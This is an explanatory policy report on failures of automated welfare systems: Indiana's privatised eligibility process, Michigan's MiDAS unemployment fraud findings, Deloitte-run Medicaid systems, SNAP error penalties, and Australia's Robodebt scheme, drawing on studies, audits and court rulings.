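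Other states' experience had also provided a warning. Florida had replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004. Texas, whose system was Indiana's model, canceled its contract with Accenture in 2007 after wrongly ending coverage for thousands of children. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Critics* reports that Indiana officials said they had learned from other states and had a better approach.

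### The lost check

Under the new system, nobody was responsible for a family's case from start to finish. An applicant who called twice spoke to two different people, and neither might know what the other had asked for. Staff often treated a mistake on a form, or one missing document, as a refusal to cooperate, which was grounds for denial. The notices did not explain what was wrong. Recipients had to resubmit documents that the county offices held only on paper. Wu and Meyer cite counts of about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009.

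Indiana's system shifted the burden of proof to the people it affected, who had to disprove results that the operator never had to establish. A woman with terminal cancer missed her renewal interview because she was in the hospital. She called to explain, but the agency ended her benefits anyway. A deaf applicant faced long delays because she could not do an interview by telephone.

State employees still approved the final decisions, but they relied on files that other people had assembled. If a contractor had lost a pay slip, the file looked the same as if the applicant had never sent it. Call center workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended denying applications early, which made their work look more timely. The contractor faced penalties for lateness but not yet for inaccuracy, so rushing an application and getting it wrong could cost it less than missing the deadline.

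### Wu and Meyer's study

The halted rollout created a natural experiment. Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer used state records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to federal tax data, to compare the 59 converted counties with those that kept their caseworkers. They excluded the two most populous counties, Marion and Lake, because they were too different from the rest.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a recession raises SNAP rolls from 10,000 people to 11,200 in a county that kept its caseworkers, while rolls in a converted county fall from 10,000 to 9,500. A before-and-after comparison of the converted county shows a 5% drop. But without the new system its rolls would presumably have reached 11,200 too, so the estimated effect is a loss of 1,700 people, or about 15%.

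The estimate is right only if both groups of counties would have followed the same trend without the new system. Converted counties were poorer and more rural, but SNAP enrollment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years, and their unemployment rates stayed similar after the change. Leaving out counties hit by the 2008 floods or adding counties across the state border to the comparison made little difference. The new system had no measurable effect on Social Security or Medicare, which IBM did not handle. Supplemental Security Income, a federal program for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell slightly, perhaps because caseworkers were no longer there to tell people about it.

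| Program | Usual time between renewals | Enrollment one year after conversion | Enrollment four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower, within the margin of chance |
| TANF | 6 months | 24% lower | No difference |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

New enrollment fell by similar amounts in all three programs, but exits differed. The share of recipients who left each month rose by about one percentage point in TANF and three quarters of a point in SNAP, but hardly at all in Medicaid. To test whether this was because TANF recipients are poorer and cope less well with paperwork, Wu and Meyer followed people who were enrolled in all three programs when the rollout began. Over three years, the system reduced these people's TANF enrollment by 11.5% and their SNAP enrollment by 4.2%, with almost no effect on their Medicaid enrollment.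 Because the same people were in all three programs, the programs' own procedures must account for most of the gap, and TANF required proof most often.

The system also screened out different people at different stages. New SNAP recipients in converted counties had earlier incomes 8.9% lower than new recipients elsewhere and were more often disabled, so the paperwork had mostly put off applicants who were better off. The opposite happened at renewal. People who left SNAP in converted counties had incomes 7.9% lower than those who left elsewhere and were also more often disabled. Wu and Meyer suggest that a burdensome process drives away both the people who need help least, who are common among new applicants, and those least able to manage the forms, who are common among people already on benefits for some time.

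SNAP was losing some of its neediest recipients, but those who remained were slightly poorer on average than before. A study of only the average recipient would have missed the loss, because the program seemed to have become better targeted.

### Why a fall in enrollment is not an error rate

These percentages don't measure how often Indiana decided wrongly. The missing 15% includes ineligible people whose removal corrected an error, eligible people who wrongly lost benefits, and people who never applied and so never received a decision. Enrollment figures can also obscure mistakes, because someone wrongly cut off in March and reinstated in May is missing for only two months.

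There is evidence that both eligible and ineligible people were removed. Wu and Meyer used audits of a random sample of active SNAP cases and found that the share of overpaid cases in Indiana fell sharply after 2008 compared with the country as a whole. They conclude that some of the people screened out were probably ineligible, though the audits cover the whole state and don't distinguish converted counties from the others. In July 2009, after complaints that people were wrongly losing coverage, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote that Indiana was failing to meet its processing requirements. Those who left at renewal were also poor, so it is unlikely that most had become too well off to qualify.

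IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract* reported in 2009 that the share of mishandled claims had risen from 4.38% to 18.2%. This is the closest figure to an error rate, but the article does not define mishandling, which may include late decisions as well as wrong ones. The state itself estimated in court that at least 80,000 of a million applications had run late over twelve months.

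### Fraud control or cutting the rolls

In *Want to Cut Welfare?*, published in The Nation, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks asks whether the loss of benefits was intentional. In the ten years after the federal welfare reform of 1996, caseloads fell by 58% nationally but only 6% in Indiana, and the new system offered a way to make the deeper cuts that the law had not produced there. Failures in Florida and Texas made the result easy to predict. Eubanks considers fraud a poor reason for such strictness, because Indiana's food stamp errors were already fairly low, at 5.3% of spending in 2005. She also reports that denials rose by 54% over three years, though some increase was likely because a recession was bringing in more applications.

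Daniels and his officials said they wanted to stop fraud, cut waste and spare people pointless office visits. In late 2008, Daniels said critics wanted to return to a system in which people had to beg for an appointment. The state openly sought to shrink its TANF caseload by moving recipients into work. Indiana would have saved little by pushing people off SNAP, because the federal government paid the full cost of those benefits. Daniels also canceled the contract himself and called it "a flawed concept", which seems unlikely if he had planned to cut the rolls secretly.

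The evidence does not establish what officials intended, but the harm can be explained without a hidden motive. The state projected its administrative savings in advance but had no comparable figure for how much wrongful denials would hurt applicants. Eubanks describes a diabetic mother of three in Muncie who lost Medicaid, went seven months without affordable insulin, and spent two days in intensive care.

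### The lawsuit between Indiana and IBM

In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM replied that 21 of them did not relate to any standard in the contract and that six more related to standards not yet in force. The state ended the contract that October. It adopted a hybrid system that kept the technology but moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, with more face-to-face meetings. The Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011) reports that Affiliated Computer Services, a subcontractor that welfare advocates blamed for many of the failures, then won a new contract worth $638 million.

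Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010. The trial judge, David Dreyer, ruled in 2012 that IBM had not materially breached the contract and awarded it about $62.7 million. The company had consistently met 19 of 24 performance indicators, such as those for document scanning and system availability. It had consistently missed the timeliness indicators, but Dreyer held that paying the small penalties made up for that. He also credited the project with reducing fraud and saving about $40 million a year.

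The Court of Appeals disagreed in 2014, finding a material breach. Writing for the Indiana Supreme Court in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, David (2016) also found a material breach, for somewhat different reasons. The court held that paying penalties did not release IBM from its duty to perform, and that benefits to the state did not offset repeated failures. It also held that IBM could not rely on the recession or the floods, because it had not used the contract's procedures for such events.

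The case ended in October 2019. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State* (2019) gives the state's damages as $128 million, less $49.5 million owed to IBM, for a final judgment of about $78.2 million. IBM therefore bore a substantial share of the loss, but only a decade after the errors. The judgment compensated the state, mainly for the extra cost of the hybrid system, not the people who had gone without food stamps or medicine.

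### Deloitte-run Medicaid systems

In newer systems, software more often applies the eligibility rules itself. The consulting firm Deloitte has contracts to build or run such systems in at least 25 states. KFF Health News' July 2026 investigation *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* describes how they can fail.

Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare form of arthritis, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 under a program for disabled people who work. The state should count only half the earnings of some disabled applicants. Her lawyer believes the computer system did not register her disability, which the state already had on record, and so applied the wrong income formula. Michigan denied her application in September. Noon paid cash for her medicines until the state reversed the decision in January.

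Mental health advocates in Michigan had earlier complained that the system was moving disabled people into a plan that covered only family planning. Since January 2025, the system has had to consider every other kind of coverage before that plan. In Tennessee, people who had lost Medicaid alleged that a Deloitte-built system did not reliably test whether disabled applicants qualified. In 2024, in a case in which Deloitte was not a defendant, a federal judge ruled that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution.

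Deloitte says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" to disabled people, and that states own the systems and set the policies. Michigan says it knows of no widespread problem. The investigation does not include an error rate that could be used to check these claims. Noon's lawyer hears of perhaps two or three such denials a month. Michigan's enrollment in the category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over about four years, but the state attributes this partly to renewals after the pandemic. As in Indiana, the decline alone cannot show how many decisions were wrong.

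Testing the system on past applicants with confirmed disabilities could find such recurring faults cheaply. When Noon called, staff did not know about the program she had applied for, so they were a poor substitute for this testing.

Such mistakes will soon matter more. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, generally from January 2027. NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* reports that states are rushing to update their software to verify details such as employment. States are to check data they already have, such as wage records, before asking people for documents. That could spare most workers the paperwork, but someone paid in cash may not appear in the data and will have to send proof, much as Indiana's applicants did. The rule exempts many disabled people, but the software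 can apply the exemption only if it has a record of their disability. Maryland plans to use AI tools to help verify work, according to The Center Square's *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten*.

### The SNAP penalty and the use of AI

The same law requires states with high error rates in SNAP to pay part of the benefits themselves. Until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits, and these states have faced only occasional penalties. From October 2027, a state will pay 5% of benefits if its payment error rate is 6% to 8%, 10% if it is 8% to 10%, and 15% if it is higher, according to a summary carried by Webull. USDA (2026), the department that runs the program, put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%. Florida, at 12.97%, could owe nearly $1 billion a year.

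Suppose a state pays out $2 billion a year in SNAP benefits. With an error rate of 10.1%, it owes 15% of that, or $300 million. At 9.9%, it owes $200 million. Lowering the rate removes $4 million of payment errors and saves the state $100 million, or $25 per dollar of error. Near a threshold, the state therefore bears far more than the full loss from an error, so it will pay for checks that cost more than the errors they prevent. If the rate falls from 12% to 11%, the state still owes 15% and saves nothing. Auditors also estimate the rate from a sample, so chance can move a state across a threshold. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that states' bills will vary considerably from year to year for this reason alone.

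Wrongful denials do not count toward this penalty. The rate measures benefits paid above or below the right amount (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*), and auditors calculate it from active cases. Paying an eligible family $100 too little counts as an error, but wrongly refusing the family altogether leaves no payment to audit. Federal rules provide for separate reviews of denials, but the results do not affect the state's bill. When a caseworker is unsure about an application, the state now takes a large financial risk by approving it and almost none by refusing it.

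Supporters of the penalty also appeal to recipients' interests. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, argues that improper payments hurt low-income households most. That is a good reason to reduce payment errors, but it does not address the problem of uncounted denials. In December 2026 the dispute was over timing. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, urges Congress not to use the farm bill to delay the penalty, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warns in *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* that some states might leave the program.

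States have responded by buying AI. Nevada has chosen a SAS product that, according to the company, analyzes every active SNAP case and identifies those most likely to contain payment errors. New York City uses AI to find mismatched calculations before a worker processes a case. Michigan, where software had earlier made false fraud findings against unemployment claimants, uses AI to review more SNAP cases than its staff could. Government Executive (2026) describes a pilot in which a tool answers caseworkers' policy questions and the caseworkers make the decisions.

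Most of these tools add a case check, the reverse of what happened in Indiana. But a check that looks only for payment errors will not find an eligible family whom the state has turned away. There is also little public evidence of how well the tools work. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the ACLU of Michigan has asked the state for evidence that its AI works on complicated applications and on those from people whose first language is not English.

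States already have much of what they need to test the AI. Their auditors review a sample of cases in detail every year, so a state could run the AI on those cases and count the real errors it finds and the correct payments it flags. The state could do the same with a sample of denials. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* advises states to check whether the cases they flag really contain errors, and to watch for growing backlogs and more denials over paperwork. The federal penalty gives states no financial reason to watch for those backlogs and denials.

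## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

In Indiana, state employees still approved each decision, even when the file was poor, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency dropped that step. From October 2013 to August 2015, its software found tens of thousands of benefit claimants guilty of fraud, in most cases without anyone reading the file. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

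Michigan had reasons to want a tougher system for unemployment insurance, which pays a weekly benefit to people who lose their jobs and is funded largely by a tax on employers. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession. State auditors had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. In 2011 the state hired the software company FAST Enterprises to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, for about $47 million.

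### From mismatch to fraud finding

Five claimants later sued over the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in a 2020 opinion in their case, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

1. MiDAS compared employers' reports with what the claimant had told the agency. A mismatch opened a possible fraud case. Staff could also open one, for example when an employer objected that the person had quit.
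2. The system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14.
3. If no reply arrived in time, the program found that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.
4. MiDAS issued notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that sum.
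5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the system demanded payment with interest and then intercepted tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

Fraud requires intent, which the program had no way to establish. People also had many innocent reasons for not replying to its questionnaires. The software reviewed claims as old as 2007, so questionnaires went to people who had moved or no longer checked their agency account. Patti Jo Cahoo drew benefits until June 2013. A questionnaire was sent to her online account in May 2014, and a year later the agency billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty, because she had not replied. Cahoo admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

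Other claimants had sent the right information, but it never reached the program. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation reprinted by Government Technology, describes records that went missing in the transfer from the old mainframe and faxed forms in an archive that MiDAS could not read. In April 2014 a judge threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had truthfully reported quitting his job.

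The agency also created mismatches by averaging wages. Benefits depend on what a person earns each week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. When the agency had no weekly figures, it spread the quarter's total evenly across the weeks. Suppose a woman is out of work for eight weeks, draws $300 a week in benefits, and then earns $1,300 a week for the remaining five. Her employer reports $6,500, which averages $500 a week over the 13 weeks, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefits. At the top penalty rate, the agency bills her for $2,400 in benefits and $9,600 in penalties. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging.

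### What staff had done before

Before MiDAS, examiners at the agency decided fraud cases. Their questionnaire gave the facts behind the suspicion, left room for handwritten answers, and warned that failure to reply would lead to a fraud finding. Under MiDAS, failure to reply could still count against a claimant, but the new form left out both the facts and the warning. It offered a choice of answers that software could process.

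CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that helped plan the project, had reported that staff were reluctant to find fraud because the consequences seemed to them too punitive. It advised the agency to change that culture and proposed the income averaging. It also recommended wording the form more clearly and having an examiner review every decision the software suggested. The agency adopted the averaging but not the clearer wording or the review.

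The human examiners' error rate before MiDAS is unknown because the state's later review covered only findings made from October 2013 onward. Examiners may well have let real fraud go. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that MiDAS handled more fraud cases in two years than the agency had in either of the two previous decades. Without MiDAS, many of the accused would probably not have faced a fraud case.

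The savings are just as unclear. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* reports that officials said the system was saving money, but it gives no amount. Kohl writes that the state laid off many of its staff but does not say how many. These accounts therefore don't show whether the savings covered even the price of the software.

### The state's review of the findings

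The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a review of less than half of its fraud findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud and that, by late 2016, the state had reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. This first round of review covered cases that the software had decided alone.

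The state finished its review in August 2017. The results below come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) and exclude 4,955 cases already resolved on appeal.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
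| All | 62,784 | 70% |

If the 40,195 include the first round, the state reversed about 74% of the software-only findings that it reviewed later.

A claimant could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Terri Sims of Kalamazoo had collected $6,800 and faced a $27,000 charge. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015) reports that the agency withdrew the fraud finding but still wanted the $6,800 because it disputed why Sims had left her job.

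The gap between 85% and 44% is the closest available estimate of how many wrong findings the missing check would have prevented. If investigators accounted for the whole gap, they prevented 41 wrong findings per 100. They may account for only part of it, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. Their cases typically involved contact with the claimant, and people who can be reached probably differ from people who never saw the letter. If investigators accounted for only half the gap, they still prevented about 20 wrong findings per 100. At $1,000 of harm each, far less than the bills described above, the cost rule would justify spending $200 a case on investigators.

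The 44% reversal rate is very poor for a process that included a person, partly because staff applied the same decision rules as the software. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for 6,872 reversals among 14,454 findings with some staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on averaged quarterly wages, which the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. Without the wage-averaging reversals, the rate would have been about 13%.

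Some people whom the agency cleared on this ground may have been guilty, because it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often did not. Still, review by an examiner offers little protection against a faulty rule if the examiner follows that rule. Validating the rule on old claims would have worked better. The agency could have taken claims for which it had weekly wages, averaged those wages, and counted how often averaging would have led to a fraud finding against someone whose weekly reports were correct.

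### Why the published counts differ

Press reports have given 20,000, 40,000 or more than 50,000 as the number of people falsely accused. The 20,000 figure comes from the 20,965 findings that the state overturned in its first round of review, which some reports treated as a number of people. The 40,000 figure appears in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), which says that staff were reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 residents. Those residents included people whose findings the agency later confirmed. The figure of more than 50,000 is the number of flagged cases, 53,633, and one person could have several.

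In its final review, the state overturned 43,928 of 62,784 fraud findings, or about 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The reviewed findings involved 49,910 people. If the ratio of findings to people was the same among the overturned findings, those involved roughly 35,000 people. Kohl applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, which the final review does not support.

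### Penalties as income

When Michigan's unemployment agency made a false fraud finding, it could recover the benefits it had paid and collect a penalty several times as large. Under the cost rule, the agency's share of the loss could therefore be negative, meaning it gained money from the error. In that case, preventing a false finding would have cost the agency both staff time and income, so no check for such errors would have been worth paying for on financial grounds alone.

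Penalties and interest went into a contingent fund. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The next year's budget used $68 million, and more than $100 million remained.

False findings probably account for less of this growth than the totals suggest, because the comparison starts two years before MiDAS and some of the penalties were valid. The state refunded $20.8 million after the full review, partly from the fund that pays benefits. In the agency's interim figures, only 13% of reversed cases involved a refund, and in many cases the agency had collected nothing toward the penalty. House Democrats complained that the state had not shown how it arrived at $20.8 million, and said the figure left out late fees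 and court costs that families had paid.

There is also no good evidence that officials tolerated the errors for the money. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal aid project for unemployed workers, suspected that the agency was producing extra findings to draw federal funds, but he had no proof. A later audit, as reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time and might have missed another $840 million. Auditors blamed incorrect programming. An agency trying to raise revenue would be unlikely to set penalties too low, so poor testing seems the likelier explanation for both kinds of error. Even so, managers have little reason to look for a fault that increases the agency's income.

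### The return of human review

Judges who heard appeals were blaming MiDAS by the spring of 2014. Stephen Geskey, an agency attorney and former director, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision rules and that nobody acted on his advice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts this in a 2021 opinion in the *Cahoo* case. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automatic fraud decisions only in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, a Labor Department official warned her that a fraud decision "may not be made by an automated system". Moffett-Massey replied that the regulations contained no such limit. That November, the Labor Department formally found that the automatic fraud decisions had broken federal rules.

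The Michigan Auditor General published two critical audits in 2016. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the February audit found that judges had upheld 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, compared with 21% of the agency's decisions in other cases. The other 92% included findings that judges modified, sent back, reversed or dismissed. The queue of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit's findings and had begun to act on most of the recommendations. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that auditors added in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before finding fraud.

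MiDAS still flagged suspicious cases, but trained staff now decided them, contacting the claimant or employer for more facts if needed. The legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the benefits.

### Lawsuits and the settlement

The first federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, settled in early 2017. The agency agreed to suspend collection on the automated findings, review them, and obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks. It also agreed to delay collection while an appeal was pending.

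The *Cahoo* plaintiffs sued individual officials and contractors for damages. In 2019 a federal appeals court let their due process claim proceed because they alleged that the state had cut off benefits and seized money without notice or a hearing. But the Sixth Circuit's 2023 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* explains that, according to the evidence, none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had also issued notices with a right of appeal months or years before it took any money. The court held the two remaining agency officials immune because no clearly established law prohibited those procedures. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

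That ruling relied heavily on claimants' right to appeal, but in practice appeals corrected few mistakes. In its review, the state overturned 43,928 findings, none of which the claimants had appealed.

Claimants did better in state court. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy existed. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) describes this as the first such holding in the state. The agency agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each, for harm that the earlier refunds had not compensated. Carr lists foreclosures, repossessed cars and failed credit checks among the consequences.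 In the same year, Kohl wrote that the agency was still garnishing the wages of some people who had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

In 2023 the state hired Deloitte, which also runs the state's Medicaid eligibility system, to replace MiDAS. Kohl puts the estimated cost at $78 million, and the agency planned to have the new system working by 2025.

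## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services averaged wages over as much as a year, compared with a quarter for Michigan's agency, and did so for far more people. Between 2015 and 2019, its software used annual tax records to estimate what welfare recipients had earned in each fortnight. The department demanded money back when the estimate was higher than the income a person had reported. Officials called this the Online Compliance Intervention, and the press called it Robodebt. In 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, quotes many of the emails in which officials designed and defended the scheme.

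### Reviews before 2015

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through offices called Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services set the policy. By law, a recipient's benefit for a fortnight depended on their earnings in that fortnight, which they reported themselves. Human Services compared these reports with the income that employers had declared to the Australian Taxation Office, and officials called each discrepancy a "match".

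A match was only a reason to investigate further, because an annual total does not show when a person earned the money. Compliance officers asked the employer for pay details, contacted the recipient and weighed the evidence they could find. If nobody could supply fortnightly figures, perhaps because the employer had gone out of business, an officer could spread the income evenly over the period. Staff instructions allowed this only after "every possible means" of finding the real figures had failed. They also warned that averaging over 12 months would give a wrong result for some people who had worked only part of the year.

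The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the old process apparently rarely overestimated people's income and drew few complaints, if any. Whatever the true error rate, officers at least tried to find out the facts before estimating someone's income.

These reviews took a lot of staff time. In November 2014 a manager wrote that Human Services had matches for 260,000 people from the 2013–14 tax year and could review about 30,000 of them, starting with the highest risks. Staff had never opened another 866,857 matches from the three previous years. At 30,000 a year, they would have needed about 29 years to clear them.

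### How income averaging created false debts

Under the new system, software made the comparison and the department sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If the person supplied their pay for each fortnight, the software used it. If they did not reply, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the job and calculated a debt. The department also planned to add a 10% recovery fee automatically when people did not respond. As in Michigan, the person affected had to disprove the result, which for some required payslips that were six years old.

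Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore counts her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she reported zero.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight on benefits. Over 13 fortnights, this gives a recipient who owes nothing a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the recovery fee.

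Accurate employment dates would prevent this mistake. If the employer told the tax office that she left halfway through the year, the software would put all her pay in the first half. But if the employer listed her as employed for the whole year, or she stayed on the payroll as a casual worker without any shifts, the false debt would remain.

Averaging can also be wrong for someone who receives benefits all year. Under the same rules, a man who earns A$2,000 every other fortnight should get no benefit when he works and A$550 when he doesn't, an average of A$275. The software would average his income to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculate a benefit of only A$100, creating a false debt of A$175 a fortnight. With small earnings, averaging can instead overstate the benefit. If he earns A$200 every other fortnight, his correct benefit averages A$525, but the software would calculate A$550 because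 an income of A$100 a fortnight doesn't reduce the benefit.

### How savings entered the design

The idea came from compliance staff at Human Services, who were looking for ways to simplify their work. In April 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, asked colleagues why they needed "additional verification" before using data from a trusted third party. That July a department lawyer raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts. The lawyers proposed that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount, but Ryman thought this would defeat the purpose.

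By November the proposal had become a possible budget measure. A manager described it as an automated debt calculation "without verification from employers". Staff would still review the highest-risk cases in the old way, so the department planned to use its least careful method on people it had less reason to suspect. Mark Withnell, who headed the division responsible, replied that savings over four years would "likely approach $1b". By January 2015 the estimate was A$1.2 billion before costs, or about A$1,400 for each of the 866,857 matches. According to a draft brief, this would more than pay for all the other proposals in the package.

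Staff tested how often averaging produced a debt, but not how often the person really owed one. In late November 2014 an official sent colleagues an analysis of matches from 2010–11. Averaging had produced an overpayment in 94% of cases and no debt in the rest, but false debts would also have counted towards the 94%. Staff could have tested accuracy by checking averaging against old cases in which employers had already supplied the real fortnightly pay, a test that Michigan's agency also neglected.

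In another analysis, recorded in a December planning document, debts were 13.06% higher when staff applied averaging. This should have caused concern. Because the figure was an average, the errors could have been much larger for people with irregular work.

On November 7, 2014, a Social Services policy officer advised that the method "does not accord with legislation", because the law required income to be assessed by the fortnight. The officer warned that some debts would be too high and that the department could not defend them before a tribunal or court. A Social Services lawyer was more cautious in December, writing that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed either opinion to Human Services before Christmas.

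Officials at Human Services thought a section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging, but they avoided asking a lawyer. In January 2015 one of Ryman's staff drafted a request for legal advice on this point. Ryman told her to hold it, writing that "we are very safe based on the policy advice we have to date".

The clearest evidence that savings determined the level of checking comes from a conference call on January 22, 2015. Andrew Whitecross of Social Services told Withnell that officials would still need to find out whether a person had received the averaged income in a given fortnight. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this. Withnell said Human Services lacked the staff to collect the information, and that it would not reach A$1.2 billion if it left out small discrepancies and people who had been on benefits for only part of the period. Many of the people he wanted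 to include were in the same position as the woman in the example.

The next day Withnell wrote to Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services, that the department could still carry out the measure under existing arrangements, "just at a higher cost". Golightly preferred to keep that option in reserve.

### What Cabinet was told

A few hours after the conference call, Withnell sent Golightly a revised description of the proposal, with no mention of averaging or the need to change the law. Social Services objected, and the version that went to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, stated that the law would need to change. Morrison signed it on February 20, 2015, and agreed that the two departments should work together on the policy and legislation.

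The warning disappeared again within a week. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that Golightly told her Morrison wanted to avoid new legislation. Wilson replied that officials could not change how they calculated income without it. On February 27 Withnell met two of Wilson's colleagues and, as he later admitted, told them that the revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. One of them confirmed this, but Scott Britton, a Human Services manager who also attended, did not remember Withnell saying it.

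After the meeting, staff edited the budget proposal on Withnell's instructions, although the planned calculation had not changed. They deleted a sentence explaining that the software would distribute income equally over the period of employment, and replaced it with a statement that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed". They also noted on a checklist that no legislation was needed.

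Some Social Services staff still had doubts, and in early March they asked Human Services to warn ministers that parts of the package might require new legislation. Human Services did not add the warning. On March 25 the proposal went to the Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet ministers who decide budget measures. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio, and the ministers relied mostly on short summaries. They approved it without learning that it used averaging or that government lawyers had doubted its legality.

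Social Services also missed later chances to discover the truth. In August 2015, Human Services planned to show two Social Services managers how the system worked, but the demonstration probably never took place. In February 2016, Wilson's office received a document explaining that tax data would be the primary evidence of income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a careful reader would at least have suspected averaging. Wilson did not recall seeing the document.

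By then, the government was relying on the savings. In December 2015 it extended the scheme to two more tax years and announced A$1.3 billion in savings over three years. During the 2016 election campaign it promised to add three more tax years. Meanwhile, a pilot had shown that the software was unfinished, communication was unclear and many recipients could not easily deal with the department online. Britton testified that, until he went on leave, he resisted Golightly's pressure to launch the full system. It went live in September 2016, while he was away, with many of the faults unresolved.

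### Appeals in place of case checks

Human Services knew that it would issue some wrong debts. An official told the Royal Commission that, in discussions with the department's lawyers, the consensus was that the risk already existed and that internal reviews and appeals dealt with it effectively. People could ask the department to reconsider a debt and then take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could change the decision.

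Relying on appeals saved money because most people do not appeal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full check of one person's earnings costs A$200. Checking 100,000 people before sending any bills costs A$20 million. If 3% of them appeal, checking only those cases costs A$600,000. The other 97,000 get no check, though many of their debts may be false.

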